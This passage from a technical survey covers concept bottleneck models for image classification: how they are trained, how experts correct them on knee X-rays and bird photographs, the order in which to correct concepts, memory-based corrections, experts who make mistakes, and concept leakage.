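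These experiments did not test projection. Projecting out a direction at every location of a layer also removes information that has spread to other locations, provided it still lies along that direction. But a network may turn a feature for "coloured patch" into a feature for "harmless-looking image" a few layers later, with a different direction. Removing the first direction from the later layer would then have no effect.

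Researchers can look for such changes by tracing a concept circuit, which links features in one layer to the features they influence in later ones. They switch off the "coloured patch" feature in an early layer, record which later features change, and repeat this up to the class scores. A strong path from the patch to "benign" would be a spurious link, and tracing it would show where a correction could still interrupt it. The circuit can only include features the researchers have found, so a gap in the path does not prove that the influence has stopped.

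A claim that a concept has been "erased" can therefore mean that the cue is gone from its location, or that a linear classifier no longer detects it in one layer. In both cases, the prediction can still depend on the cue. The direct test is to compare the corrected network's predictions for matched images with and without the cue. Xiang and colleagues ran a test of this kind by inserting patches beside malignant lesions, and the 59.9% error rate shows that their classifier still depended on the patches after filtering.

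## Knee X-rays and birds: correcting a model through its concepts

Before developers could remove the coloured patches from a trained network, they had to find where the network represented them. A concept bottleneck model needs no such search, because its designer decides in advance which number stands for which concept. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) applied this older idea to modern neural networks and tested whether people could correct predictions by changing those numbers.

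### Image to concepts, concepts to label

The model's concept predictor $g$ turns an image $x$ into $k$ concept values, $\hat c = g(x)$. Its label predictor $f$ then turns those values into the prediction, $\hat y = f(\hat c)$. To build it, Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network, resize one of its layers to $k$ units and train each unit to match one concept. Training requires concept labels $c$ as well as the usual label $y$ for every image, but the finished model needs only the image.

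Let $L_{C_j}$ measure the error on concept $j$ and $L_Y$ the error on the label. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training, with $i$ running over the training images:

- The independent scheme trains the two parts separately. The label predictor learns from the true concept values:

$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c^{(i)}_j\big), \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\big)$$

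- The sequential scheme trains $\hat g$ in the same way, but the label predictor learns from its output:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big)$$

- The joint scheme trains both parts at once:

$$\hat f, \hat g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c^{(i)}_j\big)\Big]$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight the concepts get in joint training. As it approaches zero, joint training approaches ordinary training, and as it grows, the result approaches the sequential model. With a small $\lambda$, a unit named "bone spur" may track bone spurs less closely if this improves the label prediction, and it may then carry other information about the image (concept leakage).

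### X-rays and bird photographs

The first task is to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. The data set has 36,369 data points, each showing one knee at one visit. Radiologists graded the arthritis and also recorded ten clinical concepts describing bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowing of the joint space in different parts of the knee. Koh and colleagues merged the two mildest grades, so the scale runs from 0 to 3.

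The second task is to identify the species in 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird. The concepts are 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Crowdworkers had labelled these attributes inconsistently, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, for example, every crow received the label "black wings".

The table shows the errors on new images. The knee errors are root-mean-square errors, measured in grades for the label and in standard deviations for the concepts. The bird errors are the share of wrong answers.

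| Model | Knee grade | Knee concepts | Bird species | Bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 0.240 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 0.243 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.680 | 0.175 | 0.093 |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the standard one. On the birds, the joint model had an error of 0.199, compared with 0.175 for the standard model, and the other two bottleneck models had higher errors.

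The standard model has no concept units, so Koh and colleagues measured its concept errors by training linear predictors on its activations, much as in TCAV. Because most attributes are absent from most birds, a low error rate is easier to reach, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is more informative. The F1 score was 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for the linear predictors. A developer who knows which concepts matter therefore gets more accurate concept scores by training the model to predict them than by fitting linear predictors to its activations afterwards.

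### Correcting one X-ray

Suppose a small bottleneck model has two concepts and computes

$$\text{severity} = 2\times\text{spur} + 3\times\text{narrowing} - 1.5$$

The model predicts severe arthritis if the score is positive. For one X-ray, the concept predictor gives 0.9 for a bone spur and 0.2 for narrowing, so the score is 1.8 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 0.9 and the prediction is "severe". A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an image artefact and sets its value to 0. The score becomes 0 + 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9, and the prediction changes to "not severe".

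The radiologist can also use such edits to find out which concepts determined the prediction. If she had set narrowing to 0 and left the spur at 0.9, the score would have been 0.3 and the prediction still "severe".

Koh and colleagues simulated this process on their test images by replacing predicted concept values with the recorded ones. On the X-rays, they corrected the concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one that had helped most on validation data. Correcting two concepts reduced the error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and chose the groups at random. They had to correct several groups to get a large improvement.

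In both tasks, corrections helped the independent model most. On the X-rays, it had the largest error of the three bottleneck models before any corrections and the smallest after all ten. Its label predictor had learned from true concept values, which are also what a person enters when correcting the model. The other two models' label predictors had learned from predicted values, so corrected values differed more from their training inputs.

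Part of the difference on the birds may come from how the models pass concepts to the label predictor. The sequential and joint models pass raw scores instead of probabilities, so it is not obvious which number means "present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They also built a joint model that passes probabilities. Its error before correction was higher, 0.224 compared with 0.199, but corrections worked better.

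### Accuracy does not predict the effect of corrections

Two experiments on the X-rays show that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it responds to corrections. In one, Koh and colleagues reduced $\lambda$ in the joint model from 1 to 0.01. The concept values no longer matched their names well, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error.

Koh and colleagues also replaced the label predictor, a three-layer network, with a single linear layer. In the independent scheme, this doesn't change the concept predictor, so the concept errors stay the same. The two versions' grades were also similarly accurate before correction. Even so, corrections helped the linear version less, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. A developer therefore has to test corrections directly.

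The simulated corrections also had an advantage that a real expert's would not. On the birds, the "true" attributes are those of a typical member of the species, whatever the photograph shows. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) give the example of the black tern, which has black underparts in most of the photographs but white ones in some. The majority vote labels all of them black, so when the model accurately predicts white, the "correction" changes this to black and leads the model to the right species.

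Once all the attributes were correct, the error on bird images in their experiments fell to 0%, but on SkinCon, a set of skin images, it remained at about 29%. Missing concepts can also leave some error after correction. When Shin and colleagues hid half of the concepts that determined the label in artificial data, the error after full correction was still around 13%.

The X-ray data have a related problem. Radiologists had not recorded most of the concepts for patients who never had a grade of 2 or higher on the original scale, and the researchers filled in zeros. Correcting one of these concepts to zero therefore gives the model information about the grade.

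These weaknesses affect much of the field. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, surveyed 123 papers on concept bottlenecks and found that 72 used the bird photographs. They list noisy, missing and subjective labels among the data set's faults, and add that correcting a bird's attributes has no clear practical purpose.

### Birds on changed backgrounds

A bottleneck may reduce a model's reliance on a confounder even if nobody corrects anything. To test this, Koh and colleagues cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto pictures of places. Each species had its own kind of place in the training set, but the researchers shuffled the pairs in the test set, so a species that had always appeared on a forest path might appear in a coffee shop.

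The standard model got 62.7% of the test images wrong, compared with 48.2% for the independent and joint models and 49.6% for the sequential one. According to Koh and colleagues, these three models did better because species share attributes. Black wings, for example, occur in many species and so appear against many backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting them.

The bottleneck models still did worse on the new backgrounds. Compared with the original photographs, the independent model's species error doubled, and its concept error rose from 0.034 to 0.072, or from about four wrong attributes per bird to about eight. Pasting the birds onto new pictures may have caused some of the increase, but the concept predictor probably used the background too. Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to make a model more robust.

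### Correcting a value or changing a weight

So far, each correction has changed a concept's value for one image. Whether this can help against a shortcut depends on which part of the model contains the shortcut.

Suppose the arthritis model has a third concept, "hospital tag", with a weight of 2, because tags were common on severe cases in training. A healthy knee with a tag gets a score of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the model predicts "severe". A radiologist who checks the concept values finds nothing to correct, because the X-ray does have a tag. To fix such predictions through the concept values, she would have to mark every tagged image as untagged. Setting the tag's weight to 0 removes the shortcut for all images and gives this knee a score of −1.5.

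The shortcut may instead be in the concept predictor. For example, the value for "spur" may rise whenever an image contains a tag. Setting the weight of "spur" to 0 would then also discard the evidence from real spurs. The radiologist can correct the value, but only for one image at a time. The developer can remove the shortcut only by changing the concept predictor, for instance by retraining it. The birds on changed backgrounds are a similar case because none of the 112 attributes describes the background, so there is no weight to delete.

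Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, developed a method that allows such changes of weight in an existing network. For each concept they find a concept activation vector $c_i$, using 50 pairs of images with and without the concept. The concept's value for an image with activations $f(x)$ is the projection onto this vector:

$$\frac{\langle f(x), c_i\rangle}{\|c_i\|^2}$$

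A linear classifier with few non-zero weights then predicts the label from these values. The images that define the concepts can come from a different data set, so the training images need no concept labels.

The loss in performance varies. On one set of skin lesions, a model using eight concepts had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also describe the result on a second set as a match, although the AUROC there fell from 0.821 to 0.736. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy dropped from 70.1% to 52.0%. A hybrid version recovers most of the loss by adding a second predictor that uses the activations directly, but this allows information to reach the label without passing through the concepts.

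To test weight edits, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built ten tasks with a known shortcut. In one, every training picture of a table also contained a dog, while the test pictures of tables had no dogs. They set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to 0. In a second version, they also scaled up the remaining positive weights to keep the total the same. For example, weights of 3 for "dog", 2 for "wood" and 1 for "chair" would become 0, 4 and 2. The table shows average accuracy in percent. Its last column gives, for comparison, the accuracy after retraining on pictures like those in the test.

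| Model | Unedited | Weight set to 0 | Other weights also enlarged | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 65.6 | 68.6 | 75.0 | 85.9 |
| Hybrid | 65.7 | 67.2 | 71.3 | 86.1 |

The better edit achieved almost half the gain from retraining, without using any new images. Removing "dog" helps even with pictures that contain no dog, because the concept's value is a projection, which can be negative rather than 0 in such pictures. When it is negative, the absence of a dog counts as evidence against a table, and deleting the concept's weight removes that effect.

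The hybrid model gained less, probably because its second predictor still used the dog. A similar problem affects corrections of single values. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) cites earlier findings that models of this kind get much worse when information from the input can bypass the concepts. It also tests corrections on inputs that are half noise.

The researchers knew which concept to delete in these ten tasks, so they also asked 30 volunteers who worked in machine learning to edit models for nine tasks without telling them about the shortcut. The volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to delete. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while deleting the same number at random lowered it to 60.4%. Each volunteer improved the models on average,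 but only eight did so in every task.

This result is more encouraging than that of Adebayo and colleagues, whose uninformed participants did not reject defective dog-breed models. However, the volunteers here had a different task. They had to choose concepts to delete, and a word like "cat" is easy to notice among the evidence for "keyboard". The reported accuracy also covers only the affected class, so the edits could have made the model worse on other classes.

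Setting a concept's weight to 0 leaves the rest of the model unchanged, but training without the concept might have produced different weights. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) derives an approximation of the model that such training would have produced.

### Concepts supplied by language models

Labeling 112 attributes takes 112 answers per photograph, and few data sets have such labels. Researchers therefore increasingly use one model to generate the concepts and another to score them.

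Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, used this approach to build the first concept bottleneck for ImageNet, with no concept labels and a few hours of computation. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) describes a modified version, in which the language model GPT-3 first lists concepts for each class name. The researchers discard concepts that are longer than 30 characters or nearly identical to another one. CLIP then scores every image on each remaining concept. Finally, a linear layer with few non-zero weights learns to predict the class from these scores.

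For chest X-rays, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses concepts from GPT-4o and a version of CLIP trained on medical images. It removes any concept that resembles a class label too closely or matches none of the training images well, then splits each concept's scores into two clusters, "present" and "absent". None of these steps compares a score with a person's judgement of the image, so a concept can pass every filter and still be marked incorrectly for many patients.

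Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured how using CLIP's concepts affects the accuracy of the label. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 60.0% with 527 concepts defined by text, 52.0% with 170 concepts defined by labelled images, and 70.1% for the original network. The larger number of concepts may explain the improvement over labelled images. They warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma. CLIP is therefore least able to replace the medical labels that are most expensive to collect.

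People can correct these models too. In one example from *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model predicts "barbershop" because it gives a high value to the concept of a barbershop sign. The picture contains no such sign, and setting the value to 0 corrects the prediction. In a larger test, the researchers raised the values of all concepts labelled as present in an image. As a control, they shuffled which label went with which concept and raised the same number of values, to check whether any improvement came simply from raising many values.

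*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the list of values with a written caption, from which a text classifier predicts the label. The researchers chose the 20 classes with the most errors in each data set and added one typical concept of the correct class to every caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, for example from 60.6% to 72.8% on pictures of flowers. This shows that the classifier responds to the caption, but it is weaker evidence of what a person could achieve, because the researchers used the correct class to choose the concept.

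### Which concept to correct first

An expert has time to check only a few concepts, so the order is important. Shin and colleagues compared several rules for choosing them:

- Uncertainty selects the concept whose predicted value is closest to 0.5.
- Contribution selects the concept with the largest effect on the current prediction, measured by its value times the gradient.
- Expected change considers how far the prediction would move if the concept turned out to be absent or present, and weights the two outcomes by their predicted probabilities.

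For the X-ray with a spur value of 0.9 and a narrowing value of 0.2, the rules give different results. To keep the numbers simple, the last row uses the change in the severity score, whereas Shin and colleagues use the change in the predicted probabilities.

| Rule | Spur | Narrowing | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from 0.5 (smaller is more uncertain) | 0.4 | 0.3 | narrowing |
| Contribution | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | spur |
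| Expected change | 0.1 × 1.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.36 | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 2.4 = 0.96 | narrowing |

The mistake was the spur, and only the contribution rule finds it first. The other two rules rely on the model's probabilities, which are misleading when the model is confident and wrong.

On the bird photographs, however, correcting the most uncertain attributes first worked well. Shin and colleagues halved the error with 12 corrections in this order, compared with 43 in random order. When the expert corrected whole groups of attributes, halving the error took 7 of the 28 groups instead of 11. On the skin images, expected change was the best practical rule, though its advantage over a random order was smaller. Computing expected change takes $2k+2$ runs of the label predictor for $k$ concepts, which usually cost much less than an expert's time.

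These rules score each concept separately. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, select small groups of concepts that matter in combination. They convert all concept values to yes or no, then train a set of shallow decision trees whose summed outputs imitate the label predictor. Each image follows one path through each tree, and a path involves at most three concepts. They ask the expert about the paths whose contributions differ most between classes, since these are likely to decide between competing species.

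Before any correction, the trees were less accurate than the original label predictor, at 75.9% versus 79.8% on the ordinary bird photographs and 47.9% versus 51.8% on the changed backgrounds. They became more accurate after corrections to three paths on the ordinary photographs, or one on the changed backgrounds. On the changed backgrounds, correcting seven paths gave the trees the same accuracy that the linear predictor reached after 30.

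Some of this gain comes from the yes-or-no values, which the expert can enter directly, whereas the linear model needs an artificial score such as the 95th percentile. In a separate comparison that used the same linear predictor for every rule, the order based on the trees was still much better than the one based on the linear weights. But seven paths can involve up to 21 concepts, a lot to check for one picture.

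Skirzyński and colleagues include the cost of checking in their measure of success. In one of their tests, a model decides whether a completed Sudoku is valid, and the 27 concepts state whether each row, column and block is correct. The model may refuse to answer when it is unsure. The work it saves is

$$\text{work saved} = \text{share of boards decided} - \text{average share of concepts that a person checks}$$

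Suppose a model can decide 20% of the boards alone. After a person checks two concepts on each of the other boards, it can decide 40% of all boards. The checks take 0.8 × 2/27 ≈ 0.06 of the total work, so the work saved rises from 0.20 to 0.34. A model that needed ten checks per board for the same result would save only 0.10, less than the 0.20 saved with no checks.

### Reusing earlier corrections

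A model normally uses a correction once and then discards it, so an expert may have to correct the same mistake many times. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) introduces CB2M, which adds a memory to the model. When a person corrects the concept values predicted for an image, the memory stores the corrected values together with the image's activations just before the concept layer. For a new image, CB2M finds the stored mistake with the most similar activations and applies its correction only if the distance between the two sets of activations is below a threshold.

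The next table compares the label accuracy, in percent, of CB2M and a model that the researchers retrained on the data used for the corrections. In the two tasks with digits, the concept is the digit and the label is whether it is odd or even.

| Task | Original model | CB2M | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted bird photographs | 64.8 | 69.1 | 74.7 |
| Digits, with few nines in training | 91.2 | 94.0 | 91.8 |
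| Digits with colour as the confounder | 68.6 | 74.9 | 88.1 |

The bird test was easier than it may appear because the memory already contained corrections for the undistorted versions of the same photographs. CB2M only had to match each distorted photograph to one it had stored. For the coloured digits, the researchers assumed that some corrections were available for images without the misleading link. Retraining on these data helped much more than the memory did, probably because the memory repairs individual outputs while the concept predictor continues to use colour. Steinmann and colleagues point out that a memory is easier to update than a large network, and that a person can inspect it and delete entries.

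CB2M can also use stored mistakes to decide which images a person should check. On the coloured digits, it distinguished wrong predictions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.66 for the model's confidence. On digits without a confounder, confidence did slightly better than CB2M. A confounder thus seems to make a model confident in its mistakes, which is a problem for any rule that selects images for checking only when the model's confidence is low.

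### Experts who make mistakes

Most of these experiments assume that every correction is right, which is why Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic. The X-ray test was somewhat more realistic, since most of its concept values came from a single radiologist, but no doctor worked with the model.

The assumption matters most when the model is already good. The independent bird model gets about 3.4% of the attributes wrong, or about four of 112. An expert who is right 80% of the time and replaces all the values would leave about 22 wrong. That expert could still help by checking only the attributes that the model gets wrong more than 20% of the time.

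Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a model to make this choice. For each concept, and for the label itself, the model either gives an answer or leaves it to a person. A wrong answer from either costs 1, and asking the person costs an additional $\lambda$. The cheapest policy is therefore to ask whenever

$$\lambda + P(\text{person is wrong}) < P(\text{model is wrong})$$

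Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about a bone spur and $\lambda$ is 0.05. The expected loss from asking an expert who is wrong 20% of the time is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, which is less than 0.30, so the model should ask. If the expert is wrong 40% of the time, the loss rises to 0.45 and the model should answer itself. Pugnana and colleagues simulated experts with accuracies of 100%, 80% and 60%. When the penalty for asking was very small, with $\lambda$ below 0.05, their system left every label to the expert. The method also needs training data on how the expert answers, which may be hard to collect for each doctor in a hospital.

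Sometimes the expert cannot tell whether a bird's wing is black because the wing is hidden. Researchers commonly enter 0 in such cases, and the appendix to *Concept Bottleneck Models* describes the same practice. But 0 means that the wing is not black, not that its color is unknown. Shin and colleagues tested the effect on photographs for which the model had predicted every attribute correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. As they set more of the hidden attributes to 0, the error rose to more than seven times its original level. The expert should leave the model's value in place when the feature is not visible.

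A memory such as CB2M can spread a mistake, because it applies a wrong correction to every similar image until someone deletes the entry. Steinmann and colleagues assume that feedback is correct, but they mention the danger of malicious users.

The harm done by a wrong correction also depends on how the model was trained. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a model trained on clean concept labels reached 99.8% accuracy when the researchers corrected every concept, and a few wrong corrections hardly affected it. When a model was trained on noisy concept labels, correcting every concept could not repair its errors, and slight mistakes by the expert lowered its accuracy much further. Labels from a language or vision-language model may contain this kind of noise, so a bottleneck built with them may need a more reliable expert.

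## Concept scores that carry hidden information about the label

Correcting a concept is useful only if the label predictor treats the score as a statement about that concept. Suppose a bottleneck model has to tell crows from ravens, and one of its concepts is "wing is black". Both birds have black wings, so the concept cannot separate them. The concept predictor nevertheless gives crows a score of 0.51 and ravens a score of 0.59. A person reads both as "present", but the label predictor receives the exact number $\hat c$ and computes

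$$S = 100\,(\hat c - 0.55)$$

It predicts "raven" if $S$ is positive. Crows get −4 and ravens get +4, so every prediction is right. The explanation, "raven, because the wing is black", is true of the bird but cannot be the reason for the prediction.

Rounding both scores to 1 removes the signal. $S$ is then 45 for every bird, the model classifies every crow as a raven, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50% if the two species are equally common. A user who confirms that a crow's wing is black also sets the score to 1, which turns a correct prediction into a wrong one.

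### Two measures of leakage

Researchers call this extra information concept leakage. They define it with mutual information, $I(A;B)$, the average number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. It is 0 if the two are unrelated. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, sets out two forms. Let $C_i$ be the true value of concept $i$, $\hat C_i$ its score in the model and $Y$ the label. Concept-task leakage is the information about the label that the score has and the true concept lacks:

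$$I(\hat C_i; Y) - I(C_i; Y) > 0$$

Interconcept leakage is the corresponding excess of information about another concept $j$:

$$I(\hat C_i; C_j) - I(C_i; C_j) > 0$$

Crows and ravens both have black wings, so the true value of "wing is black" gives 0 bits of information about the species. The score identifies the species, which is 1 bit of information when there are equal numbers of crows and ravens, so the concept-task leakage is 1 bit. If the list also contains "tail is wedge-shaped", which is true of ravens but not of crows, the wing score also reveals whether that concept is true, so the interconcept leakage is 1 bit too.

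The subtraction accounts for real-world correlations between concepts. If most birds with black wings also have black tails, a wing score that contains only information about wing color still predicts tail color to some extent, and only the predictive power beyond that is leakage.

Concept scores are usually continuous and sometimes vectors, so researchers can only estimate these quantities. Many use two related metrics instead. The Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) measures extra information within individual concepts, and the Niche Impurity Score (NIS) measures extra information spread across the set of concepts. Lower is better for both.

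### The first experiments

Two groups described the problem in 2021, a year after Koh and colleagues published their bottleneck models. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that when a model passes on probabilities or raw scores instead of yes-or-no values, the label predictor can get information from them about other concepts or about the label itself.

Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps of the concept predictor to see which parts of the image each concept score depended on. Accurate scores often did not depend on the relevant part. They also compared the three training schemes. According to Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, independent training met the aims of a bottleneck best, while sequential and joint training tended to put extra information about the image into the scores. The maps looked poorly grounded under all three schemes.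 Saliency maps are better suited to bird parts than to coloured digits, because a wing and a beak occupy different pixels.

### Why models leak

One cause is an incomplete list of concepts. If "wing is black" is the only concept on the list, the model can separate crows from ravens only through the wing score, so training favors wing scores that also carry information about the species. Galliamov and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs by removing half of the concepts. With the full set, the OIS of six kinds of model lay between 3.8 and 8.7. It rose to between 12.3 and 18.3 when they removed a random half, and to between 14.2 and 20.9 when they removed the half that best predicted the species.

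Joint training can also put label information into the concept scores, because the error on the label can then change those scores. Suppose the model starts by giving both birds a score of 0.59 and can only guess the species. Lowering the crow's score to 0.51 raises the concept loss for that image from $-\ln 0.59 \approx 0.53$ to $-\ln 0.51 \approx 0.67$, but the label loss falls from $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to about 0.02. The total loss therefore falls unless the concept loss has a large weight.

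In sequential training, the label cannot influence the concept predictor. Its scores may still differ slightly between crows and ravens, for example because ravens are larger in the pictures, and the label predictor can learn to use this difference. In independent training, the label predictor is trained on the true concept values instead of the predicted scores, so it cannot learn to use such differences.

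A concept predictor can use correlations between concepts as a shortcut. If black wings and black beaks nearly always occur together in training, it can derive both scores from the wings. The beak score will then be accurate for most birds but wrong for a rook, which has black wings and a pale beak. Training a model to predict named concepts therefore doesn't guarantee that each score depends on the concept it is named after.

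Rounding doesn't remove all leakage either, because a model's errors can carry information about the label. If the model wrongly marks "wing is white" as present for most ravens, that yes-or-no value helps to identify them. In experiments by Galliamov and colleagues, the independent model with yes-or-no concepts had the lowest OIS with the full set, but it was still 3.77.

### Replacing scores with the model's own answers

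Skirzyński and colleagues looked for leakage by intervening on concept scores, replacing each selected score with its rounded value, so that 0.59 became 1. This rounding doesn't change any concept from "present" to "absent" or the reverse, so if accuracy falls, the label predictor must have been using the decimals.

Their task was to sort pictures of cartoon robots into two types, using concepts such as head and foot shape. They generated the robots from a known rule, so they could supply the right concepts. They also tried sets of concepts that a language model or CLIP had chosen or labelled. The next table shows percent accuracy before correction and after replacing all the selected scores with the data set's concept labels.

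| Model | Right concepts: before | After | Concepts labelled by CLIP: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 84.5 | 92.0 | 71.9 | 53.6 |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 84.2 | 89.2 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| ProbCBM | 86.8 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 73.8 |
| ECBM | 87.3 | 91.0 | 83.8 | 72.9 |

A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. It computes two vectors from the image for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability. ProbCBM represents each concept by a probability distribution. ECBM learns the concepts and the label together. It predicts the label from an encoding of the image until someone corrects a concept.

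Corrections helped all four models when made with the right concepts, but harmed three of them when made with CLIP's labels. Replacing the models' concept scores with rounded versions lowered accuracy by a similar amount. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the models relied on leakage, and report the same pattern on two real data sets.

The concept embedding model's change is close to zero because the procedure corrected few of its images. The procedure corrects only images for which a correction is likely to change the prediction, and for this model it selected only about 5% of the robots. The other 95% could not contribute to a drop, so the result is weak evidence about how much the model's vectors leak.

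Rounding alone is an imperfect test for hidden information, because it also discards real uncertainty about the concept. A score of 0.6 for a blurred bone spur may only reflect uncertainty about whether the spur is present, and a label predictor can reasonably give it less weight than a score of 1. The loss of accuracy when the concept labels replace the scores is stronger evidence, because the labels should contain at least as much useful information as scores that are only uncertain versions of them. Some of that loss may still occur because the label predictor rarely received exact zeros and ones in training, as with the sequential and joint models for birds and knees.

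### Penalising the extra information

Many researchers regard leakage as a defect. They argue that if a score carries information beyond the concept it is named for, a person cannot reconstruct the model's reasoning from the listed concepts, and correcting the score may delete or distort that extra information.

Galliamov and colleagues try to remove the extra information with a penalty based on the information bottleneck, a principle for keeping what is useful for a prediction and discarding the rest. Let $X$ be the image, $Z$ the activations before the concept layer and $C$ the model's concepts. Training should maximise

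$$I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) - \beta\, I(X;C)$$

The first two terms reward concepts that the activations support and that predict the label. The last term limits how much the concepts reveal about the image, and $\beta$ sets its strength. In the crow example, a wing score that is the same for both species reveals less about the image than one that takes two values. But the penalty does not distinguish improper information from proper information. A useful difference between crows and ravens also raises $I(C;Y)$, so the objective can favour keeping it.

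They tested two ways of approximating this objective. The table shows results on the bird photographs for the approximation that estimates $I(X;C)$ directly. "Hard" models pass on yes-or-no values, and "soft" models pass on probabilities. IntCEM is a concept embedding model trained to respond to corrections, and AR-CBM predicts the concepts one after another.

| Model | OIS, no penalty | OIS, penalty | Accuracy, no penalty (%) | Accuracy, penalty (%) |
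|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 4.69 | 2.00 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| Hard, joint | 4.31 | 2.56 | 65.0 | 65.5 |
| Hard, independent | 3.77 | 3.69 | 64.4 | 69.1 |
| ProbCBM | 4.30 | 2.57 | 71.8 | 73.4 |
| IntCEM | 8.74 | 6.07 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
| AR-CBM | 3.90 | 2.72 | 76.1 | 77.4 |

The OIS fell in every row and accuracy rose, although a network without a bottleneck reached 91.9%. The gains were less consistent elsewhere. On AwA2, a set of animal photographs, several penalised models were slightly less accurate than the originals. The hard independent model, for example, fell from 83.6% to 82.3% or 83.4%, depending on the approximation.

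The reason for the improvement is also uncertain. Galliamov and colleagues tracked mutual information during training and found that ordinary bottleneck models retained less information about the image than the penalised ones, which is the opposite of what the penalty should produce. They suggest that the ordinary models discard useful features along with the noise. Part of the gain may also come from the modified, probabilistic version of each model that the penalty required.

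Their evidence on corrections is hard to interpret. They report that penalised models become more accurate with every group of concepts corrected, while the soft joint model's accuracy dips partway through. But they also report an average accuracy of 64.6% for the penalised soft joint model over the sequence of corrections. A model that starts at 72.6% and improves at each step cannot average 64.6%, so the two figures must come from different conditions.

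### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is. If a data set of animals has no concept for "scales", a model restricted to the listed concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles. The missing information is $I(Y;X\mid C)$, the information the image adds about the label once the true concepts are known. When this is large, a model can be accurate only if some of it reaches the label predictor by another route.

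To show how much accuracy is lost by closing that route, Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A hybrid model with 500 free units beside the 22 concept scores reached 73.3% accuracy, while an independently trained bottleneck reached 47.6%. Their concept scores were about equally good, with an average AUROC of 0.937 for the hybrid and 0.939 for the bottleneck.

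A leaky model's design and training determine whether correcting its concepts improves accuracy. Correcting the crow's wing score did damage because it overwrote the number that contained the hidden signal. In a hybrid model, the free units keep their values when someone corrects a concept. In a concept embedding model, a correction selects the vector for "present" or "absent", and both vectors still contain information about the image. These models also receive random corrections during training. When Espinosa Zarlenga left out the random corrections, or used a large hybrid without special training, correcting concepts no longer improved accuracy.

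The proposed remedy is an additional loss, computed after replacing all the concept scores with their true values $c$. For a hybrid model with free units $z$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y(f(c, z), y)\big]$$

With a large weight on this loss, the hybrid model's accuracy rose as concepts were corrected. After several corrections, it was higher than the independent bottleneck's accuracy with all 22 concepts correct.

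Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the leaked part $R$ of the representation to contain the information that the concepts lack:

$$I(Y;R\mid C) \approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$

Localisation requires what a concept contributes to the label to lie in the part that a correction changes. If $\bar C_i$ is that part for concept $i$, $R_i$ is the concept's leaked part and $-i$ stands for all the other concepts, the condition is

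$$I(Y;\bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i\mid C_{-i})$$

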